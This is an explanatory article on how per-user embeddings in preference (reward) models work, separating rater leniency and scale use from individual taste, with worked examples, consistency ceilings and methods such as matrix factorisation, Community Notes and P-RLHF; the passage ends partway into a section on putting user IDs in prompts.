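# Per-user embeddings in preference models: how they work and whether they capture individual rating patterns

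## Preference models and the parts of a person's rating pattern

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers or generated images. The score is meant to predict how people will rate an output or whether they will choose it over another. Developers use these scores to train and steer the systems that produce the outputs. Most preference models learn from the pooled judgements of many people and give each output the same score for everybody. But people disagree, so researchers have tried adding a user embedding, a vector of numbers that represents one person, as an input. The model can then score the same output differently for different people.

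A person's ratings reflect their taste, but also how generous they are, how much of the scale they use, and how inconsistent they are from one day to the next. This makes it harder to establish whether their embedding captures anything about their taste.

### Learning a score from ratings or from choices

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design of a preference model for text. Developers add a small linear layer to a language model to turn the model's final internal state into one number, the score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The meaning of the score depends on the data used to train the model.

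Some datasets contain ratings. For example, *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected some 70,000 ratings from about 200 people, who judged AI-generated images one at a time on a slider from bad to excellent. A model learns from a rating $s$ by adjusting its parameters to reduce the squared error, $(s - r(x,y))^2$. If several people rate the same image and the model has no information about who is rating, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their ratings. A population model, which is trained on everyone's data without that information, therefore learns averages.

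Other datasets record only which of two responses a person preferred. The usual rule here is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, and dividing top and bottom by $p_i$, turns this into the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between two scores:

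$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

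If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the next training step moves the two scores towards the right order.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training on choices as logistic regression on score differences, so the raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. A score of 4 from a model trained this way is meaningful only in comparison with another score, whereas a 4 from a model trained on five-point ratings means roughly "four out of five". Sensible checks on a model trained on choices are its held-out accuracy (the share of choices not used in training that it predicts correctly), how well its probabilities match observed frequencies, and the results of training another system on it.

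Researchers have compared training on ratings with training on pairwise preferences, using a dataset that has both for the same responses, and the results conflict. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found the best version of each about equal on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, with scores of 92.7 and 93.0. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared them across a pool of base models and found that training on ratings did better by a large margin. For personalisation, the more important difference is that ratings and choices reveal different parts of a person's behaviour.

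Once trained, the score becomes a target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ sets its strength. There are cheaper routes. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Maerten and colleagues steer an image generator by optimising the prompt until the resulting images score well for a given user, and leave the generator itself alone.

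### Putting the user into the score

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where pooling fails. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, and another prefers the reverse. A shared score can only average the two preferences, so both answers get about the same score and neither user gets what they like. If a share $p$ of people prefer the formal answer, the score difference that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. An even split gives a difference of zero. If 90% prefer the formal answer, the difference is 2.2, and the model always ranks the two answers wrongly for the other 10%.

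Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, express the remedy as a change from $r(x,y)$ to $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ identifies the user. A model can't calculate with a label such as "user 417", so it needs an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the user. In the simplest version, these numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Conditioning the score on the embedding means including these numbers in the calculation, so the same response can get different scores for different users.

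A weighted sum shows how this works. Lee and colleagues describe a family of models in which several shared scorers each rate a response on one aspect, such as formality or conciseness, and each user has a set of weights over them:

$$r(x,y,u) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

Suppose a formal answer scores 0.9 on formality and 0.2 on conciseness, while a casual one scores 0.2 and 0.6. A user who weights formality at 0.8 and conciseness at 0.2 gives the formal answer a total of 0.76 and the casual one 0.28. If the weights are swapped, the totals become 0.34 and 0.52, so the casual answer ranks higher. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a closely related model in which the user's weights multiply the difference between the numerical representations of the two responses.

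Training moves a user's embedding in whatever direction lowers the loss, so the embedding can encode things other than taste. If the easiest reduction comes from learning that a person rates harshly, and the design allows it, the embedding will encode harshness.

### What goes into one rating

Designers of recommender systems faced this problem long before designers of chatbots did. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) split a film rating into the overall average, how far the film's ratings tend to be from that average, how far the user's ratings tend to be from it, and an interaction between that user and that film. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 below average. The first three parts predict that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars, without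 using any information about which films he likes. They warned against explaining the whole rating through the interaction, because the general tendencies of users and films account for much of the variation.

Their sum leaves out one habit. Some people spread their ratings over the whole scale and others bunch them in the middle. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this with a slope for each rater, which converts a point of model score into points on that rater's own scale. Putting the pieces together, the rating that user $u$ gives to item $i$ is

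$$s_{ui} = b_u + a_u\, q_i + t_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

Here $q_i$ is item quality, the rating an average person would give. The rater offset $b_u$ is the person's general leniency or harshness, which is the same for every item. The factor $a_u$ describes how they use the scale, with 1 as the norm. The term $t_{ui}$ is the person's individual taste for that item, and $\varepsilon_{ui}$ is noise.

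A single rating isn't enough to distinguish taste from noise. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces, then rate them all again a week later. A departure from the average that appears both times is taste, and the rest is error. A preference model has to score outputs that the person has never seen, so a user embedding can usefully learn only the part of taste that recurs across similar items. Fondness for one particular painting counts as taste in a repeat-rating study, but it helps a model only if it extends to similar paintings.

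The offset is awkward in another way. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, consider a listener who gives 1, 2 and 3 to recordings that average 3, 4 and 5. Perhaps this person uses the scale differently and agrees with everyone. Perhaps they really do enjoy all three less. The ratings cannot settle it. Researchers in this field therefore report two versions of a "beholder index", the share of private taste in all the consistent variation. If $V_S$, $V_J$ and $V_{J\times S}$ are the variances due to the items, the raters and their interaction, the two versions are

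$$bi_1 = \frac{V_{J\times S}}{V_{J\times S}+V_S}, \qquad bi_2 = \frac{V_{J\times S}+V_J}{V_{J\times S}+V_S+V_J}$$

A rater's offset, their tendency to rate everything higher or lower than other raters do, can be treated as meaningless or counted as taste. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) cautiously infer personal taste only from the interaction between rater and stimulus. That is the better choice for preference models too, because a dislike that applies equally to every output gives no guidance on which output to produce.

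The interaction mixes taste with differences in how raters use the scale, because these variance analyses have no separate term for scale use. When a rater stretches the scale, the extra amount $(a_u - 1)\,q_i$ varies with both the rater and the item, so part of it is counted in the interaction and inflates taste's apparent share of the variance.

### Three raters and three items

A small example, free of noise, shows how far these parts can come apart.

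| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A and B differ only in offset, with B rating every item two points lower. They choose the same item from any pair. C has the opposite taste and always chooses the other item. But B and C have the same average rating, 2, so a measure of leniency would give them the same score.

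A population model trained on these nine ratings predicts the item averages, 3, 2.67 and 2.33, for everyone. Its mean squared error is 1.48. Each rater has three pairwise choices to predict, and the model gets six of the nine right, including all of A's and B's but none of C's. Adding a learned offset for each person reduces the mean squared error by 60%, to 0.59, but the model still gets only six choices right. Its predictions for C are now 2.33, 2 and 1.67, which have the right average but reverse C's order. Only a term that lets the items affect C's scores differently can correct the order.

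The example also shows that taste is relative to the group. When measured against the averages of all three raters, A and B each have taste terms of +0.67, 0 and −0.67, while C has −1.33, 0 and +1.33. Without C, the averages become 4, 3 and 2, and the taste terms of A and B become zero, even though their ratings have not changed.

C's ratings happen to equal 6 minus A's, so one could describe C as a rater with a slope of −1. The term "use of the scale" therefore makes sense only when the slope is positive. Negative slopes seem to be rare. Raj found one among 1,394 people who rated chatbot responses, though the method pulls every estimate towards the average and would hide some others.

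### Why the offset cancels in a comparison

Leave taste and noise aside for a moment and give each user a score with an offset and a scale, $r(x,y,u) = a_u\, q(x,y) + b_u$. Put two responses to the same prompt, with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$, into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_u(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big((a_u q_1 + b_u) - (a_u q_2 + b_u)\big) = \sigma\big(a_u (q_1 - q_2)\big)$$

The offset $b_u$ cancels out. With their ratings as scores, A's 5 over 4 and B's 3 over 2 both give a 73% probability of choosing the higher-rated response. The loss does not depend on $b_u$, so training on choices cannot learn it. The same is true of anything that depends on the user and the prompt but not on the response. For example, if someone marks down every answer about politics, that habit does not affect their choices between two answers to the same political question.

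The scale $a_u$ remains, but as long as it is positive, it changes only how far the predicted probability is from 50%, not which response is favoured. If two responses differ in quality by one point, the predicted probability of choosing the better one is 62% at a scale of 0.5, 73% at a scale of 1 and 95% at a scale of 3. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead divides the score difference by a "temperature", which is equivalent to $1/a_u$. In choice data, a person with a low scale looks the same as a person who chooses inconsistently.

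Taste can reverse a choice. Adding it back gives

$$P_u(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(a_u (q_1 - q_2) + t_{u1} - t_{u2}\big)$$

and the prediction flips whenever the difference in taste points the other way and outweighs the difference in quality. For C, item 1 leads item 2 by 0.33 in average quality and trails it by 1.33 in taste, which leaves C preferring item 2 by a full point.

Much the same division appears when the score is used to train another model. An offset raises or lowers every candidate's score equally, so best-of-N sampling picks the same response and reinforcement learning has the same optimum. A scale also leaves the best-of-N pick unchanged, but in reinforcement learning, multiplying the score by $a_u$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength $\beta$ by $a_u$, so the trained model moves further from its starting point when $a_u$ is above 1 and less far when it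 is below 1. The scale can therefore matter in practice even though it doesn't indicate which of two responses a person prefers.

### A weak and a strong sense of "capturing" a person

Raj's results show the split in real data. Raj takes the scores of an existing preference model and fits an offset and a slope for each rater, pulling both towards the average when the rater has supplied few ratings. The test data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The typical error on held-out ratings (the root mean squared error) fell from 25.52 points to 23.33, or 8.58%. Offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and slopes alone by 0.74%. Offsets still reduced the error after Raj shuffled the preference model's scores so that they carried no information about the responses.

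Pairwise accuracy was 68.34% both with one calibration shared by all raters and with a separate calibration for each rater. Raj proves that per-rater calibration cannot change this accuracy when the slopes are positive. It did reduce the Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7% on average, with a minority of users accounting for most of the improvement. Offsets cancel within a rater's own comparisons, so the improvement can only come from the slopes, which make the model's confidence more accurate without changing its predicted choices.

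The claim that a user embedding "captures individual rating patterns" has two meanings. In the weak sense, the embedding improves predictions of a person's ratings, and a single number for leniency can be enough to achieve that. In the strong sense, it improves predictions of which outputs the person will prefer, including where they differ from the majority, which requires the embedding to encode individual taste. The preference model of Maerten and colleagues is trained on ratings with squared error and learns an embedding for each user in the training data, so a lower rating error from such a design could come from leniency alone. Checking whether the model orders pairs of images correctly for one user at a time rules out that explanation.

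## How much individual difference there is to learn

A user embedding can improve on a population model only where people disagree and each person's choices are stable enough to predict. A population model can already predict a response that everyone picks, and even a perfect description of someone's taste can't reliably predict their choice today if they might choose differently tomorrow. Dong and colleagues use "room for personalization" to mean the gap between the population model's accuracy and the highest accuracy that individual users' consistency allows.

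### Disagreement in three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three collections of pairwise choices. In the table below, a pair is contested if at least one user chose differently from the rest, and highly contested if at least 30% of users went against the majority. The table also shows the range across users in how often their choices match the majority vote.

| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Accuracy under majority vote | Self-consistency |
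|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (synthetic) | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect |
| Reddit TL;DR (human) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |
| Personal-LLM (synthetic) | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect |

The users in P-SOUPS are simulated and deliberately given opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. They split so evenly that the majority vote predicts each user's choices little better than chance. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models in place of eight people. One of them agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so a perfect model of the majority would be wrong about that user on the other 67%. These simulated users always give the same answer to the same pair, so a personalised model could in principle reach 100% accuracy on both datasets.

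Reddit TL;DR contains human choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who had made the most choices, and the majority vote matches each of them at least 81% of the time. This slightly overstates how much they agree, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority (five people flipping coins would each match it 69% of the time). Even so, an embedding has much less to add here than on P-SOUPS, and Dong and colleagues found large gains from personalisation on P-SOUPS and small ones on TL;DR. Their population model reached only 64% accuracy on TL;DR, well below the majority vote, so a better population model might close much of that gap without any information about individuals.

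Dong and colleagues could not measure the TL;DR annotators' consistency because they had no repeated judgements. They guess that human consistency is at most 0.9, based on reliability coefficients for survey answers, but those coefficients are on a different scale from the share of choices that a person repeats.

### From consistency to a ceiling

Suppose a rater prefers one response in every pair but records the wrong choice with probability $e$. If the errors are independent, two judgements of the same pair agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the repeat rate $c$ is

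$$c = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A rater who repeats 80% of their choices therefore has $2e(1-e) = 0.2$, which gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{0.6}}{2} \approx 0.113$$

The best possible model always predicts the response that the rater really prefers. It is wrong only when the rater makes an error, so its accuracy is 88.7%. The general formula is

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is higher than the repeat rate because an error in either of the rater's two judgements can make them disagree, while the model has to match only one judgement. If a population model predicts 70% of this rater's choices correctly, it is about 19 points below the ceiling. A better population model may close some of that gap without a per-user embedding, by predicting more accurately what people in general prefer.

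The accuracy of rating predictions has a similar limit. A model that correctly predicted the average rating a person would give each item if they rated it many times would still have a typical error equal to the spread of that person's ratings around those averages.

By the same arithmetic, contested pairs are weak evidence of individual taste. If five raters had identical preferences and each independently made errors 11.3% of the time, at least one would dissent on 45% of pairs, close to the 49% in TL;DR. But two would dissent on only 10% of pairs, compared with 27% in TL;DR, so noise at this uniform rate doesn't explain the data. The extra splits could come from real differences in taste or from pairs so close in quality that everyone is nearly guessing.

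### When errors are not independent

The figure of 88.7% assumes that the rater is equally error-prone on every pair. A rater who is perfectly reliable on 60% of pairs and guesses on the other 40% would also repeat 80% of their choices, because half of the guesses would match by chance. But the best possible accuracy for this rater is 80%, because a model can match only half of the guesses on average. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs fall between these cases, so with a repeat rate of 80% and a population model at 70% accuracy, the room for improvement is between 10 and 19 points.

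Maerten and colleagues found that their model's accuracy on pairs of images rose to nearly 80% when they excluded pairs that a user had rated similarly. They attribute the lower accuracy on similarly rated pairs to random variation in the ratings. That is plausible, but images that a person rates far apart are probably also easier for a model to tell apart. The data can't separate the two explanations because the users did not rate any image twice.

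A rater can also make the same mistake twice, because they remember their earlier answer or because the same misleading feature sways them both times. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in the two sessions, the share of choices that change is $2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.5, a repeat rate of 80% implies an error rate $e$ of 27.6%. A model that always predicted the person's real preference would then match 72.4% of their recorded choices, barely above the population model's 70%. Another model might score higher by learning what causes the repeated mistakes, such as a habit of picking the longer response without reading it, but it would be predicting the mistakes and not what the person wants.

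Real changes of taste have the opposite effect. If someone's preferences shift between the two sessions, the repeat test counts the shift as error, so the calculated ceiling is too low for a model that has their recent choices.

### How often annotators repeat their choices

Few studies have directly measured how consistently preference annotators repeat their own judgments, and those studies are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", which again suggests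 that errors are more common on close calls.

For a repeat rate of 68%, the simple formula gives a ceiling of 80%. If the errors all come from a subset of pairs on which people guess, the ceiling is 68%. Both ceilings are rough. The repeat rate comes from 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way, and probably more because only ten people made the comparisons. The rate might also have been higher with a forced choice, because participants could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer apparently counted as a failure to repeat.

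The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices of people outside its training data. The repeat rate for such choices implies a ceiling on accuracy between 74% and 85%, so personalization and all other improvements could together add about 1 to 12 points.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases among PRISM's 0-to-100 ratings of chatbot responses where the same person happened to rate two nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another.

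Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the person in the first example had no real preference about the greeting, in which case there is nothing for an embedding to learn. The person in the second example may have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Both reactions could be part of their taste, but a fixed embedding can't predict which one they will have on a given day.

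Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether rating errors are symmetric. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. They interpret this as a directional bias that standard noise models would miss. Part of the pattern could be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, an embedding trained on such ratings could represent a person as lenient when their low ratings partly reflect inconsistency.

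Consistency also depends on the question. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original, even when the responses were in reverse order. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, but these ratings were still much more consistent than scores of both 10 and 100 for the same greeting. A repeat rate from one task may not apply to another, so it is safest to repeat some questions in each dataset. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects judgements about how robots should act, had every participant answer the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios again.

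Researchers sometimes use agreement between different people as the ceiling instead. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound for models trained on the data. But the formula for repeat rates also applies to pairs of people, and it gives a best possible accuracy of between 71% and 83% for a population model predicting one expert's choice. A personalised model could do better, because some of the disagreement between experts may be stable taste.

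### Shared and private taste in ratings

Ratings of films, art, faces and voices give a better idea of how large the individual part can be. Netflix released more than 100 million film ratings for a competition that began in 2006. Koren and Bell's *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* reports a standard deviation of 0.41 stars for the users' offsets and 0.48 for the films' offsets, which gives variances of about 0.17 and 0.23. To win, a team had to bring the root mean squared error below 0.8563 stars, which is a mean squared error of 0.733. So even after teams had spent almost three years modelling both offsets and taste, the unexplained part was nearly twice as large as the variances of the two offsets combined.

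Netflix's original system had a mean squared error of 0.905, and the winning threshold was 0.172 lower. Not all of this reduction came from better models of taste. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes first improving the estimates of the offsets, which also improved the models built on them.

The remaining 0.733 includes users' inconsistency, which Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) examined in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, and any stable taste that the models failed to infer from a user's other ratings. The two can be separated using the repeated ratings that Leder and colleagues collected for art and faces. The table breaks down the variance in ratings from participants who rated according to their own taste.

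| Source of variance | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater and item together (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater offset | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session effects | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Excluding the offsets, private taste makes up 74% of the consistent variance for artworks and 36% for faces. A population model that knew the average rating of every artwork would explain only about a sixth of the variance in individual ratings. Private taste could explain at most another 46.5%, and an embedding can learn only the part of it that carries over to similar works.

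These shares depend on which items people rate. Leder and colleagues chose artworks and faces that varied widely in appeal, because a more uniform set can exaggerate the role of private taste. Two responses from the same language model may be close in quality, which would make individual taste look more important than it would with more varied responses.

Other studies find a similar range. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites earlier correlations between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's, which were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. Even for the same faces, agreement depends on the trait being judged. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of gender correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other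 people's, so there was little individual difference to learn. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37.

Individual ratings can be hard to predict even when the private share is large. In Bruder and colleagues' study of voices, private taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the stable variance, depending on the style of singing or speech. But the average correlation between a listener's first and second ratings was only 0.49, and for one listener it was slightly negative, which would have left an embedding almost no stable pattern to capture.

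People can disagree even when their average ratings are reliable. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while the ratings of two individuals typically correlated at about 0.40. With enough raters, individual differences cancel out in the average, so a population model can have precise training targets and still predict individuals poorly.

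The instructions given to raters also affect how much individual taste their ratings show. Leder and colleagues asked the rest of their participants to rate the items as other people would. In this group, private taste accounted for 38.2% of the variance for artworks, down from 46.5%, and 19.2% for faces, down from 25.7%. Guidelines that tell annotators what counts as a good response could similarly make their ratings show less individual taste than their own choices would.

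## Learning one embedding for each known user

The most direct way to give each user an embedding is to keep a lookup table with one row of numbers for every user in the training data. The model uses a user's ID only to find the right row, which is that user's embedding. A table with 32 numbers for each of 1,500 users has 48,000 entries, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a language model.

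### How training fills the table

The rows usually start as small random numbers, because starting from zero can stall training. In a model that multiplies a user vector by an item vector, the gradient for each vector is proportional to the other vector, so if both start at zero, neither changes. If all the entries start at the same nonzero value, they get the same updates, so a vector of 32 numbers carries no more information than a single number.

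In choice data, a training example consists of a user ID, a prompt, the response the user chose and the one they rejected. Suppose the ID is 417, and row 417 contains the weights $w = (0.1, -0.2)$. The shared part of the model turns each response into two features, and the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's are $\Delta = (1, 0.5)$. The score difference is $w \cdot \Delta = 0$, so the predicted probability of the user's actual choice is 50%. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss for this row is

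$$-\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot\Delta)\big)\,\Delta = (-0.5,\,-0.25)$$

With a step size of 0.1, the row moves to $(0.15, -0.175)$. The score difference rises to 0.0625 and the predicted probability to 51.6%.

The other rows are not used in this calculation, so their gradient is zero. The shared parameters receive a gradient from every user's examples. One user's choices can therefore improve predictions for another user only through the shared parameters. For example, if other people's choices improve the features, row 417 is multiplied by better features.

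Regularisation adds a penalty on large entries, usually $\lambda$ times their squared size. A rater offset shows the effect most simply. If someone's $n$ ratings are on average $d$ points higher than the rest of the model predicts, the offset that minimises the squared error plus the penalty is

$$b_u = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,d$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and an average difference of one point, a user with five ratings gets an offset of 0.5, and a user with 45 ratings gets 0.9. The offset stays close to zero for users with little data.

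Leaving out the penalty is especially risky with choice data. If a user has made no more comparisons than the row has entries, there are almost always values for the row that predict all of them correctly. Scaling those values up keeps lowering the loss, so the row grows without limit and the predictions approach certainty, even though they are based on only a few choices.

Shrinking a row towards zero makes sense only if zero is a good guess. When a user's row supplies all the weights in the score, a row of zeros gives every response the same score. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* avoids this problem by splitting the weights into a shared vector and a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$, with a separate penalty for each part. A user with few comparisons then gets almost the same predictions as the average user.

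People who contributed no training data have no row. The system can give them a generic row, fit a new row to some choices they make later, or compute an embedding from their past choices with a network called an encoder.

### Offsets and taste in matrix factorisation

Recommender systems used lookup tables long before chatbots existed. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a vector, and adds their product to the offsets that Koren and colleagues used for film ratings:

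$$\hat s_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $b_u$ and $b_i$ are the offsets of the user and the item, and $p_u$ and $q_i$ are their vectors. If the actual rating exceeds the prediction by $\epsilon$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the user's numbers as follows:

$$b_u \leftarrow b_u + \eta(\epsilon - \lambda b_u), \qquad p_u \leftarrow p_u + \eta(\epsilon\, q_i - \lambda p_u)$$

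The offset moves by the same amount whatever the item was. The vector moves towards the item's vector after an unexpectedly high rating and away from it after an unexpectedly low one. When a lenient person rates many kinds of items, the updates to their vector point in different directions and largely cancel, while the updates to their offset add up. But if they have rated only westerns, the model can't separate leniency from a love of westerns.

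This model fits the example of raters A, B and C exactly, using vectors of a single number. The overall mean is 2.67, the item offsets are 0.33, 0 and −0.33, and the item vectors are 0.67, 0 and −0.67. Raters A and B both have a vector of 1, but A's offset is 1.33 and B's is −0.67. Rater C has the same offset as B and a vector of −2. For C and the first item, the model predicts $2.67 - 0.67 + 0.33 - 1.33 = 1$, the rating C gave.

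### Viewpoints learned from votes on Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, uses this model at scale. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers vote on whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, described its algorithm. A vote counts as 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the prediction is

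$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The rater's offset $i_u$ measures leniency, and the note's offset $i_n$ measures how helpful people find it after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. The viewpoints $f_u$ and $f_n$ are each a single number. The algorithm learns them from the votes alone, with no information about anyone's politics.

The penalties determine how much of the voting pattern the model attributes to viewpoint. In the 2022 version, the penalty was 0.15 on offsets and 0.03 on viewpoints. Suppose only raters with a viewpoint of 1 have voted on a note, and their votes average 0.4 above what their leniency predicts. The model could raise the note's offset, its viewpoint or both. The exact fit with the smallest total penalty adds 0.33 to the viewpoint and 0.07 to the offset. If raters with a viewpoint of −1 like the note just as much, changing its viewpoint would improve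 the prediction for one group and worsen it for the other, so the model has to raise the offset. A note needed an offset of at least 0.40 to be labeled "currently rated helpful".

Half the raters had cast eight votes or fewer, which made the estimates noisy. Wojcik and colleagues dropped raters with fewer than ten votes and notes with fewer than five, which left 3,261 of the original 7,544 raters. They then removed raters who often disagreed with the provisional labels or had written poorly rated notes, which cut the remaining raters and votes by about half. Representing each viewpoint with two numbers instead of one reduced the typical error on held-out votes only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one.

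In a survey of Twitter users outside the programme, Democrats found the algorithm's selections about three percentage points more helpful than baseline selections, and Republicans about ten. This is only indirect evidence that the learned viewpoint is related to politics, because the people surveyed were not the raters whose viewpoints the algorithm had estimated.

Community Notes uses these numbers to estimate and remove the influence of each rater's viewpoint, then gives each note one score for everybody. A personalised system would instead keep the product $f_u f_n$ and rank notes differently for each reader. Both uses depend on how people vote. In simulations, Truong, Wu and colleagues found that the Community Notes algorithm suppressed many helpful notes and was highly sensitive to raters' behaviour (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025).

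### Putting the embedding in front of the prompt

A lookup table for items works when many people rate the same films or notes. Usually nobody has rated a chatbot's next response, so the table has no row for it. Personalised models for text therefore keep the user table but replace the item table with a language model, which computes a representation of any response.

One way to combine the two is to insert the user's embedding into the language model's input. A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector before processing it. In soft prompting, developers put extra vectors in front of the text. These vectors don't correspond to any words, and training sets their values directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, used this technique in a method called P-RLHF. Each user's embedding is the sum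 of a generic embedding and a personal offset:

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

Despite its name, this offset can encode taste as well as leniency, because it changes how the language model processes everything that follows it.

P-RLHF trains the language model with direct preference optimisation, which uses people's choices without a separate preference model. The language model itself supplies the score: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely it is to write the response than the starting model was. This score goes into the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Li and colleagues calculate the loss twice for each choice, with the user's own embedding and with the generic one, and mix the results:

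$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(e_u) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(e_0)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, training would never use $e_0$ on its own, so the model could predict poorly for a new user even if it predicted well for everyone in the table. The second term trains $e_0$ on every user's choices, so the predictions for a new user are roughly those of a population model. In two of their experiments, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and gave each user ten vectors.

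With ten vectors per user and 4,096 numbers per vector, a table for 1,500 users needs about 61 million numbers. To reduce this, P-RLHF has a cluster version, in which all users share $K$ embeddings and each user has only $K$ weights for mixing them. With ten clusters, the total falls to about 425,000 numbers, but the model can represent only tastes that correspond to some mixture of the ten shared embeddings.

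To check that the embeddings could encode opposite preferences, Li and colleagues relabelled the choices of ten annotators so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. An empty summary is the best possible output for someone who always prefers the shorter text, but the training data contained none. The result shows that an embedding can reverse a preference, and that a system can push a learned preference far beyond anything the person chose.

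### Why not just write the user's ID in the prompt?

Instead of using an embedding table, a developer could write "user 417" at the top of the prompt and train the language model as usual. Before training, the label gives the model no information about the person, so this can work only if the model learns to associate the label with that person's choices.

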